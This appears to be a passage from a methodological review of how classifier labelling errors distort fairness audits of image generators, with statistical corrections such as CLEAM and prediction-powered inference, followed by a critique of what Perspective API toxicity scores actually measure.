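*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the three classifiers was 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference, and after the study it became normal to report accuracy for combinations of gender and skin tone or race.

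The three companies released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31 and 23 per cent of these women. The errors were therefore fixable, but the companies that had fixed them were mostly those already audited.

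Kärkkäinen and Joo showed that more varied training photographs help. On their three outside collections, a classifier trained on FairFace identified gender correctly for 95 per cent of women and 96 per cent of men, and its accuracy differed by about one point between White and non-White people. Race was much harder to predict. The classifier matched the annotators for 93 per cent of White faces and 82 per cent of Black ones, but for only 38 per cent of Southeast Asian faces and 25 per cent of Latino ones. Merging the East and Southeast Asian categories made the task easier, and the same classifier was 88 per cent accurate for the combined group.

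These tests used photographs of real people, whereas a generated image may show melted features or no person at all.

### Six thousand images labelled by hand

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, compared automatic labels on generated images with human ones. They wrote 100 prompts, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer", covering professions, personalities, activities, objects and places. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike Photoreal each produced 20 images per prompt, for a total of 6,000. Two annotators labelled every image independently and then discussed their disagreements. Before discussion they already agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

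The annotators could not assign a gender to 12.48 per cent of the images. Some showed several people, nobody, or only a person's back, and the annotators still disagreed about others after discussion. Excluding these images, like discarding photographs from FairFace, removed the most ambiguous faces from the figures for classifier accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues then ran seven automatic detectors on the images. Three of them use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. CLIP can classify a face by comparing its scores for captions such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". Like Shen and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues scored each generator by the gap between the shares of men and women, averaged over prompts. Based on the human labels, the generator Dreamlike had an average gap of 0.631.

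| Detector | Accuracy on men (%) | Accuracy on women (%) | Usable images kept (%) | Unusable images removed (%) | Bias score for Dreamlike (human labels: 0.631) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.5 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.600 |
| CLIP-Prob | 99.7 | 94.3 | 19.1 | 98.1 | 0.801 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 96.5 | 37.4 | 66.2 | 45.1 | 0.718 |
| BLIP-2 | 98.8 | 88.3 | 63.7 | 38.3 | 0.662 |
| Face++ | 98.1 | 77.1 | 97.9 | 71.2 | 0.594 |
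| MiVOLO | 98.8 | 81.4 | 98.9 | 15.0 | 0.613 |
| FairFace | 98.7 | 88.3 | 98.4 | 71.6 | 0.596 |

Every detector was less accurate on women than on men. CLIP-Prob had the highest accuracy but gave the least accurate bias score. It scored Dreamlike's bias at 0.801 instead of 0.631, a relative error of 26.95 per cent. This moved Dreamlike from the least biased of the three generators to the second least biased.

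CLIP-Prob had the highest accuracy but was the least suitable classifier for measuring a generator's bias. It discards every image for which its confidence is below 90 per cent, which removed four-fifths of the images that people could classify. Its accuracy was high because the remaining images were easy. Only about three remained per prompt, and with so few, chance alone would give an unbiased generator an average gap of 0.50, compared with 0.18 for 20 images. The remaining images may also have been more stereotyped than the discarded ones.

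Plain CLIP assigns a gender to every image, even those without a person. FairFace first looks for a face, which removes most of the unusable images. Its bias score for the Dreamlike generator was 5.6 per cent below the one from human labels, but its scores for the other two generators were within 1.5 per cent.

A good average can also hide errors on individual prompts. MiVOLO came closest to the human score for Stable Diffusion XL, with a difference of 0.93 per cent. But its score for a typical prompt was off by 0.158 on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), roughly the effect of mislabelling one or two faces in 20. Mistaking women for men overstates the imbalance among lawyers and understates it among nurses, so such errors partly cancel out over many prompts, but the score for nurses alone is still wrong.

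Lyu and colleagues built a detector that combines FairFace's face detector with CLIP's gender labels and a filter for pictures of several people. Its score came within 1.23 per cent of the human score for all three generators. They designed it after studying the other detectors' mistakes on these 6,000 images and tested it on the same images, so it may be less accurate on other images.

### Unhappy women

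Accuracy on women also depends on how an image generator depicts them. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati et al., 2026) used two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 26,400 faces from prompts such as "Front photo of a happy Asian woman". The prompts varied by race, gender and adjective, with ten adjectives and a version without one. The study then ran three free face-analysis tools, DeepFace, InsightFace and FairFace, on the images and counted a label as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt.

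On faces from the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace classified 68.7 per cent of "happy" women as women, but only 11.3 per cent of "unhappy" ones. InsightFace's figures were 84.8 and 28.5 per cent. DeepFace was correct for at least 98.5 per cent of men, whatever the adjective. On faces from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, DeepFace classified 9.7 per cent of unhappy women as women. InsightFace did so for 12.3 per cent of unhappy women overall and 1 per cent of unhappy Black women.

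FairFace did far better. It recognised 91.3 per cent of unhappy women from the older generator and, for each negative adjective, at least 88.7 per cent of women from the newer one. For men, its rate never fell below 98.9 per cent.

FairFace classified nine out of ten of the "unhappy women" pictures as women, so the faces must have contained enough information to identify gender, and most of DeepFace's errors on the same pictures were due to DeepFace rather than the image generator. Nobody checked by eye whether the pictures looked like women, so the generator could have caused some of the apparent errors.

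An earlier pilot, *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2025), suggests a cause. Women in images generated from prompts with negative adjectives tended to look older, frown and wear no make-up. Other research has found that gender classifiers rely heavily on cosmetics around the eyes and lips, which would mean they partly measure grooming. The researchers had not yet separated the effects of age, expression and make-up, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. It would be easy to test by adding lipstick to the same faces and counting how many labels change.

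The direction of these errors matters more for auditing an image generator than their number. They label women as men, most often when the women look sad or plain. If a generator drew equal numbers of unhappy men and women, an audit with DeepFace would count almost no women.

### The prompt as answer key

The most favourable recent results come from Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*. They developed a method for making the people within one picture more diverse. They relied on FairFace to show that the method worked, so they tested the classifier first. They prompted two generators, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for groups of two to four people of the same race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". They kept the pictures in which a detector found the right number of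 faces, leaving 1,832 cropped faces.

FairFace assigned the race given in the prompt to 95.7 per cent of the faces, CLIP to 95.3 per cent and DeepFace to 87.7 per cent. For gender, the figures were 99.7, 99.9 and 92.7 per cent respectively. The three classifiers also largely agreed with one another.

The same FairFace project had reported 25 per cent accuracy for Latino faces in 2019. The new test used only faces from four races (White, Black, Asian and Indian) and counted an answer of "Latino" or "Middle Eastern" as an abstention. The researchers left out those two categories because earlier work had found that classifiers often confuse them with others. The 95.7 per cent figure therefore applies only to the categories that classifiers handle best.

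Taking the prompt as the true label also makes a test easier. A generator prompted for a Black woman produces a face with the features that most strongly suggest "Black woman" in its training data. In an audit, the prompt is "a nurse" or "a carpenter", which doesn't steer the generator towards a clear example of any race. The test therefore measures accuracy on typical faces, but an audit also includes ambiguous ones. No prompt can supply the right label for those, so the only available reference is how a panel of viewers perceives them.

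CLIP's result is also weakened by the fact that both generators interpret prompts partly through text encoders from the CLIP family. A generator guided by CLIP's encoding of "an Indian man" may well produce faces that CLIP classifies as Indian men, whether or not people would. Agreement among the classifiers does not resolve this, because they would all tend to label a typical face the same way.

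The test can still rule out a classifier, since one that failed on such faces would be useless. DeepFace's score of 93 per cent on gender is a concern, given that the other two exceed 99. Wei and colleagues found a similar ranking on 40,000 generated faces whose prompts specified race, gender and age. FairFace matched the prompt's gender for 99.2 per cent of the faces, DeepFace for 81.3 per cent and InsightFace for 77.5 per cent. On race, FairFace scored 87.9 per cent with Indian and Latino faces merged into one category and 78.9 per cent with the two kept separate.

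### Disparities too large to be errors

Wei and colleagues defend their audit by arguing that some disparities are too large for a classifier's mistakes to explain, which is also the argument that supports monitoring. They generated 56,000 faces with eight generators and labelled them with FairFace. They then compared the mix of races with the world's population using total variation distance, which is the smallest share of faces that one would have to relabel to make the two distributions match. The distance was 0.81 for a generator called Proteus. If Proteus's faces were in fact representative of the world's population, FairFace would have had to mislabel at least 81 of every 100, almost all in the same direction, which is far more error than the tests of FairFace have found.

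The argument is weaker for smaller disparities. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image, the distance was 0.23. FairFace's race labels differed from the prompt for 12 per cent of the test faces, and errors at that rate could account for up to half of the distance. The error rate in the audit may be higher, because the test prompts named a race and the audit prompts did not. Wei and colleagues emphasise that FairFace almost never confuses Asian and White faces, but in their tests with emotional expressions, it assigned another race to 20 to 30 per cent of the faces prompted as White.

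Classifier errors matter even more when the group being counted is small. Wei and colleagues report that young Black women appear less often than expected from each generator's separate shares of young, female and Black faces. The gap is convincing for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 6 such faces in 1,000 against an expected 23. For FLUX the count is 19 against an expected 25, a difference that chance could produce even if the classifier made no mistakes.

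Wei and colleagues' results on emotion show how much depends on the choice of classifier. FairFace labelled 42 per cent of the faces female when the prompt mentioned no emotion, but under 5 per cent when it asked for an angry person. DeepFace's errors could have produced a drop this large even if the generators had not changed the mix of men and women. If DeepFace recognised only 11.3 per cent of angry women as female, as it did with unhappy women, it would have labelled just under 5 per cent of the faces female (42 × 0.113). FairFace's errors were too small to explain the drop. Even at its worst rate in Doh and colleagues' study, 88.7 per cent, the share of women would have fallen only to about 37 per cent, and in Wei and colleagues' own tests on faces with specified emotions, it recognised at least 97 per cent of the women.

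## How labelling errors change a measured group share, and how to correct it

Labelling errors distort a measured group share when an attribute classifier mistakes more women for men than men for women, or the reverse. The size of the distortion depends on the classifier's accuracy for each group and on how often the generator draws each group. If the two kinds of mistake are equal in number, they cancel out, and the share stays correct even when many faces are mislabelled.

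### From the true share to the measured one

Let p be the true share of men among a generator's faces, where "true" means the share that the reference labels would give. Let a₀ be the fraction of men that the classifier labels "male", and a₁ the fraction of women that it labels "female". The label "male" then goes to two sets of faces. Correctly labelled men make up p × a₀ of all faces, and mislabelled women make up (1 − p) × (1 − a₁). Adding them gives:

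measured share = p × a₀ + (1 − p) × (1 − a₁)

Suppose the classifier correctly labels 98 per cent of men (a₀ = 0.98) and 90 per cent of women (a₁ = 0.90), close to what Lyu and colleagues found for plain CLIP. If half the faces are men, the measured share of men is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.54, so a balanced generator appears to favour men slightly. A developer who adjusts the generator until the measured share is 50 per cent will overshoot. Solving 0.50 = 0.98p + 0.10(1 − p) for the true share p gives p = 0.40 / 0.88, so the generator would produce about 45 per cent men and 55 per cent women.

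If the same classifier, which mislabels 2 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women, is applied to a generator that draws 83 per cent men, the measured share is also 83 per cent. There are so many more men than women that the two kinds of error cancel. Stable Diffusion's average split was about 83 to 17 before Shen and colleagues fine-tuned it. The same classifier can therefore give an accurate share before fine-tuning and a wrong one afterwards.

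Measured shares of rare groups are more vulnerable to labelling errors. Suppose a group's true share is 10 per cent, and a classifier correctly labels 90 per cent of its members but also gives the label to 5 per cent of everyone else. The measured share is then 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135, or 13.5 per cent, and a third of the faces with the label do not belong to the group. If the generator never produced faces from the group, the measured share would still be 5 per cent.

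Anyone who knows the two accuracies can run the formula backwards:

p = (measured share − (1 − a₁)) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1)

For the rare group, the correction gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.10, which is the true share. A measured share of 3 per cent would give −2.4 per cent, which is impossible. Either the measured share was low by chance or the assumed accuracies are wrong for these images.

The division also magnifies sampling error. With accuracies of 0.70 and 0.65, the divisor is 0.35, so a sampling error of 2 percentage points in the measured share becomes nearly 6 points in the corrected share. If the two accuracies add up to 1, the labels carry no information about the group and no correction is possible.

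### Several groups

With more than two groups, the measured shares also depend on which wrong label a face receives. A confusion matrix records these errors. In the invented example below, each column shows how a classifier labels the faces of one group.

| Label given | East Asian faces | Southeast Asian faces | All other faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
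| Other | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Suppose the true shares are 20 per cent East Asian, 20 per cent Southeast Asian and 60 per cent other. The measured East Asian share is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 27.2 per cent. The same sum along the other rows gives 12.8 per cent Southeast Asian and 60 per cent other. The combined Asian share is still correct at 40 per cent, but the measured East Asian share is more than twice the Southeast Asian share, although the true shares are equal.

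The shares can be corrected by solving the three rows as equations for the three true shares. The solution is unstable when two columns are similar, as the first two are here. If chance shifted one percentage point of the measured share from East to Southeast Asian, the corrected shares would shift by almost four points. Merging the two categories removes the instability, but the measure then no longer distinguishes between them.

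*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1970 paper by Levy and Kass, on screening people for bacteria in their urine, as one precedent for the method.

### Measured shares against hand-labelled faces

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested whether an accurate classifier gives an accurate group share, as researchers who evaluated image generators had long assumed. They generated about 9,000 faces with each of two generative adversarial networks (GANs) and about 2,000 with Stable Diffusion. Four Mechanical Turk workers judged each image independently, and the majority answer became the reference label. The workers labelled gender as male or female and, for the GAN images, also recorded whether the hair was black. They could mark a poor image "unidentifiable", which removed 3 per cent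 of the GAN images and 1 per cent of the Stable Diffusion images.

The researchers then measured the shares in the usual way, by averaging the classifier's results over 30 batches of 400 images. They expressed the error as a fraction of the hand-labelled share. For the GAN StyleGAN2, the hand labels gave 64.2 per cent women. The best of four classifiers, which recognised 94.7 per cent of women and 98.3 per cent of men, gave 61.0 per cent, a relative error of 4.98 per cent. The worst, which recognised 80.1 per cent of women and 91.9 per cent of men, gave 53.2 per cent, which would have looked nearly balanced. Its relative error was 17.13 per cent. Across both GANs and both attributes, every error fell between these two.

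For the Stable Diffusion prompt "a photo with the face of an individual", the hand labels gave 18.6 per cent women and CLIP gave 20.3. Teo and colleagues report this gap of 1.7 percentage points as an error of 9.14 per cent because they divide it by the women's share. Divided by the men's share, the same gap would be 2.1 per cent. A better classifier also removed most of the error. In a supplement to *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, CLIP's errors on gender for the same two GANs were 1.71 and 0.91 per cent.

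Classifier error also mattered little when the effect was large. The hand labels gave 22.6 per cent women for the prompt ending in "one person" and 54.8 per cent for "a person". CLIP's uncorrected figures, 24.1 and 55.6 per cent, support the same conclusion.

### Improvements smaller than the error

Teo and colleagues found that the classifier error was larger than the improvements reported in earlier research. A 2020 paper reported that a training method called importance weighting gave a relative improvement of 2.35 per cent in gender balance, measured with the same classifier code that produced the 4.98 per cent error. Later papers reported further gains over importance weighting of 0.75 per cent for one method and 0.32 per cent for another, which Teo and colleagues had developed.

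An improvement smaller than the measurement error can still be real. If the classifier's accuracies for the two groups, a₀ and a₁, are the same on both generators, the measured difference between the generators' shares is the true difference multiplied by a₀ + a₁ − 1. This factor is about 0.95 for a good gender classifier, so the generators stay in the correct order even when both measured shares are wrong.

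When the researchers re-evaluated importance weighting on a pair of GANs that they trained themselves, correcting for labelling errors raised the measured shares but did not change their order. The uncorrected share of the larger gender group was 72.7 per cent without importance weighting and 68.0 per cent with it. After correction, the shares were 73.8 and 69.0 per cent, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. For black hair, the correction raised both shares by about 7 percentage points and again left the order unchanged. Earlier papers may therefore have understated the bias of their generators but still ranked them correctly.

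The smallest claimed improvement, 0.32 per cent, corresponds to a change in a group's share from 42.43 to 42.57 per cent. That is a difference of 0.14 percentage points, whereas chance alone typically moves a measured share by about half a percentage point, even with 12,000 images.

### The CLEAM correction

The correction that Teo and colleagues propose, CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement), applies the backwards formula and adds a confidence interval. It works as follows:

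1. Measure the classifier's accuracy for each group on labelled validation photographs.
2. Generate several batches of images, classify them, and record the measured share in each batch.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of those shares.
4. Subtract 1 − a₁ from the mean and divide by a₀ + a₁ − 1.
5. Find the ends of the 95 per cent interval around the mean, which lie 1.96 standard deviations, divided by the square root of the number of batches, on either side. Convert both ends in the same way.

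For the best classifier on StyleGAN2, step 4 gives (0.610 − 0.017) / 0.930 = 0.638, with an interval from 0.629 to 0.646. The hand-labelled share is 0.642. For each GAN and attribute, the correction cut the average error across the four classifiers from more than 8 per cent to 1.24 per cent or less. Puzzlingly, the paper reports a corrected share of 0.636 for the weakest classifier, while that classifier's published accuracies give 0.626. Both are far more accurate than the uncorrected 0.532.

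The supplement also tests the correction on real photographs mixed in known proportions. A classifier for the attribute "young" measured a true share of 90 per cent as 69 per cent, and CLEAM corrected this to 90.5 per cent. When the true share was 50 per cent and the classifier was about equally accurate for both groups, the raw share was slightly more accurate than the corrected one, because the raw share had no error to remove.

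Calibration methods adjust a classifier's confidence scores so that they behave more like probabilities, but this does not correct the measured share, which depends on the final labels. Temperature scaling, the most popular method, leaves every label unchanged. In the supplement's test, the average error was 12.4 per cent with or without temperature scaling, compared with 2.0 per cent for CLEAM.

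CLEAM's interval covers chance variation among the generated images but treats the two accuracies as exactly known. Suppose someone estimated the 94.7 per cent accuracy from 500 photographs of women. The true figure could easily be 2 percentage points higher or lower, which would move the corrected share by about 1.4 points, more than the 0.9 points the published interval extends on either side.

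### What later papers did instead

Several later papers check the classifier, replace it or allow for its errors differently. *FairQueue* (2024), from the same research group as CLEAM, does not mention CLEAM in its main results. It measures balance with a mixture of CLIP, other ready-made classifiers and human evaluators. For gender, it reports a discrepancy equivalent to a share within half a percentage point of 50 per cent. With the accuracies that Teo and colleagues measured for CLIP, a perfectly balanced generator would appear to produce 51.2 per cent women, so a gap of half a point is too small to interpret without a correction.

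*BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for social bias in image generators, seeks a better labelling model. On 1,000 generated images, a vision-language model fine-tuned for the task matched the labels of ten annotators 100 per cent of the time for sex, 98.6 per cent for race and 95.2 per cent for age. Such high agreement makes a correction less urgent for large groups, but if a group's true share is 2 per cent, mislabelling 1 per cent of the other faces as members would still raise its measured share to almost 3 per cent.

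*EquiSteer* (2026), which presents a method for balancing generated images, first had two annotators label 600 images without knowing which version of the generator had made each image or what the classifier had predicted. Because GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, agreed with the annotators, the study used it as the reference on roughly 1,600 images per condition and recalculated the gaps between groups. This shows whether a result depends on the choice of classifier, but any systematic difference between GPT-4o's labels and people's becomes part of the reference.

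A statistical test can also allow for labelling errors without correcting the share. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, audited 10,000 GAN faces with a classifier that correctly labelled 97 per cent of men and 95 per cent of women. They randomly flipped 3 per cent of the "man" labels and 5 per cent of the "woman" labels, ran the test, repeated this many times and took the median result. An imbalance that disappears when labels are flipped this way is too weak to report.

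Flipping labels requires knowing how often each label is right, which depends on the mix of faces. In the rare-group example, two-thirds of the labels for the group are right when its true share is 10 per cent, but 95 per cent would be right if its true share were 50 per cent. The share of wrong labels measured on a balanced validation set can therefore be badly wrong for a generator that produces an unbalanced mix, even if the classifier recognises each kind of face equally well in the validation and generated images.

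### Adding a small human-labelled sample

An auditor can avoid borrowed error rates by having people label some of the audited images. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method, which builds on a technique from survey sampling. For a group share, the estimate is:

estimate = (machine share among the images without human labels) − (machine share minus human share among the images with them)

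Suppose a generator produces 10,400 faces. The classifier labels all of them, and human raters label 400 that the auditor picks at random. The classifier labels 54 per cent of the other 10,000 faces as men. Of the 400, it labels 216 as men, while the raters label 200 as men. The classifier overstates the share of men among those 400 faces by 16 / 400, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 54 − 4 = 50 per cent.

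The machine labels make this estimate more precise than the human labels alone. Its 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 × √(V₁/400 + V₂/10,000) either side, where V₁ is the variance of the difference between machine and human labels, and V₂ is the variance of the machine labels. If the classifier mislabelled 20 women as men and 4 men as women in the human-labelled sample, V₁ is about 0.058 and V₂ about 0.248, which gives 50 ± 2.6 per cent. The 400 human labels alone would give 50 ± 4.9 per cent, and it would take more than 1,400 human labels to match the narrower interval without the classifier.

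The method makes no assumptions about how the classifier works or how accurate it is, but it requires that the labelled and unlabelled images are random draws from the same population and that the classifier was trained without the human labels. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a variant for cases where the same small human-labelled sample must also train the classifier.

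Poor predictions make the interval wider. If the classifier guessed at random, the interval in the example would grow to ±7.0, wider than if we used the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the machine labels a weight calculated from the data. When the weight is near zero, the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, reaches a similar estimate by correcting individual labels. Every item receives an adjusted value:

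adjusted value = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

Here R is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher chose it for labelling. In the example, π is 400 / 10,400, so 1/π is 26. A face without a human label keeps its predicted value of 1 for "man" or 0 for "woman". A labelled woman who was misclassified as a man gets 1 + 26 × (0 − 1) = −25, because she also represents 25 similar mistakes among the unlabelled faces. The average over all 10,400 faces is again 50 per cent.

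This version allows π to vary. An auditor could send raters every face that the classifier labels "Southeast Asian" and only one in fifty of the rest, and the formula would weight them accordingly. The auditor must know each probability, and none may be zero. The adjusted values can also go into a regression, for example to estimate how the share of women varies with the occupation in the prompt.

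Egami and colleagues tested the method on text, with 100 human labels per dataset and a language model as the classifier. On a toxicity dataset, the model labelled 57 per cent of texts correctly, and the share calculated directly from its labels was wrong by 34.8 percentage points. On misinformation, it labelled 78 per cent correctly, but the share was still wrong by 9 points. The corrected estimates had almost no systematic error in either case, and their 95 per cent intervals contained the true share about 95 per cent of the time.

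Adding machine labels barely improved the toxicity estimate, where the typical error fell from 5.0 percentage points with human labels alone to 4.9. For misinformation, it fell to 4.3, roughly what 135 human labels would have achieved without the model. When the classifier is weak, nearly all of the estimate's accuracy comes from the human labels, and the benefit of the method is that it prevents the classifier from making the estimate worse.

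### When the validation images differ from the audited ones

CLEAM and the confusion matrix depend on classifier accuracies measured on other images. Teo and colleagues found that accuracies on real photographs were within two percentage points of those on GAN faces, but their conditions were favourable because the GANs were trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA, and the classifiers were trained on the same collection. They warn in the supplement that the correction could perform poorly if the validation set is unlike the generated images.

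Correcting a measured share can make it less accurate if the classifier's accuracies come from a different kind of image. On CelebA-HQ portraits, CLIP correctly classified 99.8 per cent of women and 97.5 per cent of men. On the more varied generated images that Lyu and colleagues labelled, it correctly classified 90.2 per cent of women and 97.5 per cent of men. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people in such varied images are women. CLIP's labels would give a share of 28.8 per cent. An auditor who corrected this with the portrait accuracies would get 27.0 per cent, which is further from the true share than the uncorrected figure.

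The correction fails when the classifier's error rates differ greatly between the images used to estimate them and the images being measured. DeepFace correctly labelled 68.7 per cent of the "happy" women that Doh and colleagues generated with Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only 11.3 per cent of the "unhappy" ones. If half of a set of unhappy faces were women, DeepFace would report about 6 per cent, and a correction based on happy faces would raise that only to about 7 per cent. Fine-tuning a generator against a classifier can also change the classifier's error rates.

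A classifier's overall error rate can change with the mix of faces, even when its accuracy for each group stays the same. Wei and colleagues used an attractiveness classifier that was wrong for 23 per cent of female faces and 9 per cent of male ones. Given the shares of women that FairFace found, the attractiveness classifier's overall error rate would be about 15 per cent for prompts that mentioned no emotion and 10 per cent for "angry" prompts, because nearly all the angry faces were male.

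Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning do not rely on classifier accuracy rates measured on other data, because their human labels come from the audited images. They fail if someone reuses those labels for a new generator, a new set of prompts or a later version of the same model. They also fail if raters skip difficult images, because the labelled sample is then no longer random and the estimate describes only the images that people found easy to classify. Lyu and colleagues' annotators could not assign a gender to one image in eight.

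### Correcting towards the raters

All these corrections estimate the group share that the reference raters would have found if they had labelled every image. The "true" figure of 64.2 per cent women in StyleGAN2's output is the share of usable faces labelled female by majority vote among a few Mechanical Turk workers, so CLEAM would reproduce any systematic mistake those workers made. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in the human labels, and that accurate labels may not be feasible in some settings.

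*BiasIG* describes its labelling model as better than human consensus in ambiguous cases, but agreement with human labels cannot show that. A correction also cannot restore a category that the labels omit, such as "androgynous", or determine whose perception the labels should represent. If two panels of raters sort the same faces differently, their labels will yield different corrected shares, each with a valid interval.

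## What a toxicity score measures

Correcting a classifier's errors brings its output closer to human raters' judgments, so it matters what the raters were asked. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. But Hartmann and colleagues examined the labelling instructions behind Perspective API, which are partly public, and found that raters could call a comment toxic if it met either condition alone.

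The labels Jigsaw used to train Perspective cover more text than the definition does, because the definition requires both conditions and the rater instructions require only one. A footballer who writes "you were useless today, you donkey" to a teammate is being rude, but the teammate may well laugh and reply. A polite comment that gives away the end of a film may make people who have not seen it leave the thread. A rater who followed the instructions could label both comments toxic, although neither fits the definition.

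Perspective also returns separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks. Jigsaw defines each in one sentence but doesn't explain how they relate to toxicity or whether together they cover all of it. This makes content validity hard to check, because nobody outside Jigsaw can list the parts the toxicity score is supposed to include.

### A score for isolated text

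Perspective ignores the situation in which people write, and it also ignores most of a long text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Talas and Hutchings that the service scored only the first 501 characters, roughly 80 words, and that its documentation did not mention this limit. A chatbot's reply that turned abusive after that point could get the same score as one that stayed polite.

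Jigsaw describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. But Jigsaw scaled it on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and toxic comments are much rarer in real discussions. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a Jigsaw paper, used a test set of 31,866 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Raters had labelled 9.6 per cent of them toxic.

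Suppose the score were exactly right for the half-and-half collection, so that 70 per cent of the comments scoring 0.70 there were toxic. If toxic and harmless comments elsewhere resemble those in the collection, the score converts as follows:

odds that a comment is toxic = [score / (1 − score)] × [toxic share / non-toxic share]

On the Wikipedia pages, a comment that scores 0.70 has odds of 2.33 × (0.096 / 0.904) ≈ 0.25 of being toxic, or a probability of about 20 per cent. On a forum where 1 per cent of comments are toxic, the probability for the same score is about 2 per cent. The average score across a forum is therefore not an estimate of how much of its content is toxic.

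A higher score also does not mean a worse comment, because a classifier can be nearly certain that a mild insult is toxic and unsure about a veiled threat. Expected maximum toxicity averages scores, so it treats a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 as equal to one from 0.8 to 0.9, although nothing in the scale justifies this. Counting the texts above a threshold avoids the averaging but makes the result depend on the threshold. Jigsaw recommended 0.7 for removing comments, Gehman and colleagues used 0.5 for language models, and many papers do not report their threshold.

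### Does toxicity drive people away?

Jigsaw's definition includes a prediction about behaviour, and a randomised experiment bears on it. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from one randomly chosen group and hid nothing from the other. It removed about 7 per cent of what the first group would otherwise have seen.

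The first group, for whom the extension hid toxic content, spent 9.2 per cent less time on Facebook, or 1.3 minutes a day, and saw 27 per cent fewer advertisements there. This is the opposite of what would be expected if toxic content drove people away. The group also spent 22 per cent more time on a set of other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. In a second experiment, with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments underneath.

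The extension used Detoxify, an open classifier trained on labeled comments released by Jigsaw, to hide everything that scored above 0.3. The experiment therefore comes close to testing the predictive validity of such scores, and the prediction failed, at least for time spent on a platform. This result is consistent with a 2021 observational study by Saveski and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, in which toxic conversations on Twitter drew more replies, in longer chains, than other conversations.

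But people can leave a discussion without leaving the site. Someone who abandons an ugly thread and scrolls for another twenty minutes has left the discussion, as the definition predicts, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues would have recorded only the twenty minutes. Also, most people who see a toxic post in a feed are bystanders. For the targets of toxic comments, the evidence favours Jigsaw's definition. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis by Smirnov and colleagues of 57 million Wikipedia comments, which found that toxic comments could substantially reduce how much work volunteer editors do.

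Time spent is also a poor guide to whether people are better off, since a person may read on because a post has upset them. Participants in the second experiment found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar inoffensive one, but they found a profane post more entertaining. Northwestern University (2026) describes another experiment, in which a redesigned feed showed people less toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment of the platform. That feed also showed more constructive posts and fewer posts from the most prolific users, so the result does not isolate the effect of toxicity.

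The same comment can repel its target, amuse one bystander and draw another into an argument. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Jigsaw treated a reaction that varies between readers as a property of the text. It is safer to read a Perspective score as a prediction of whether Jigsaw's raters would have called the text toxic than as a prediction of what readers will do.

### Identity terms

Dixon and colleagues reported that early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5 per cent of all comments, so the classifier treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

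To correct this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, to the 127,820 training comments, choosing passages with the identity terms that toxic comments used most disproportionately. To test the result, they inserted many identity terms into set phrases, some harmless ("I am a … person, ask me anything") and some not ("I hate all …"). They calculated how far each term's rate of false alarms differed from the overall rate, then added up the differences. The total fell by 29 per cent, from 74.13 to 52.94, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. The retrained classifier still treated some groups' names as much stronger signs of toxicity than others.

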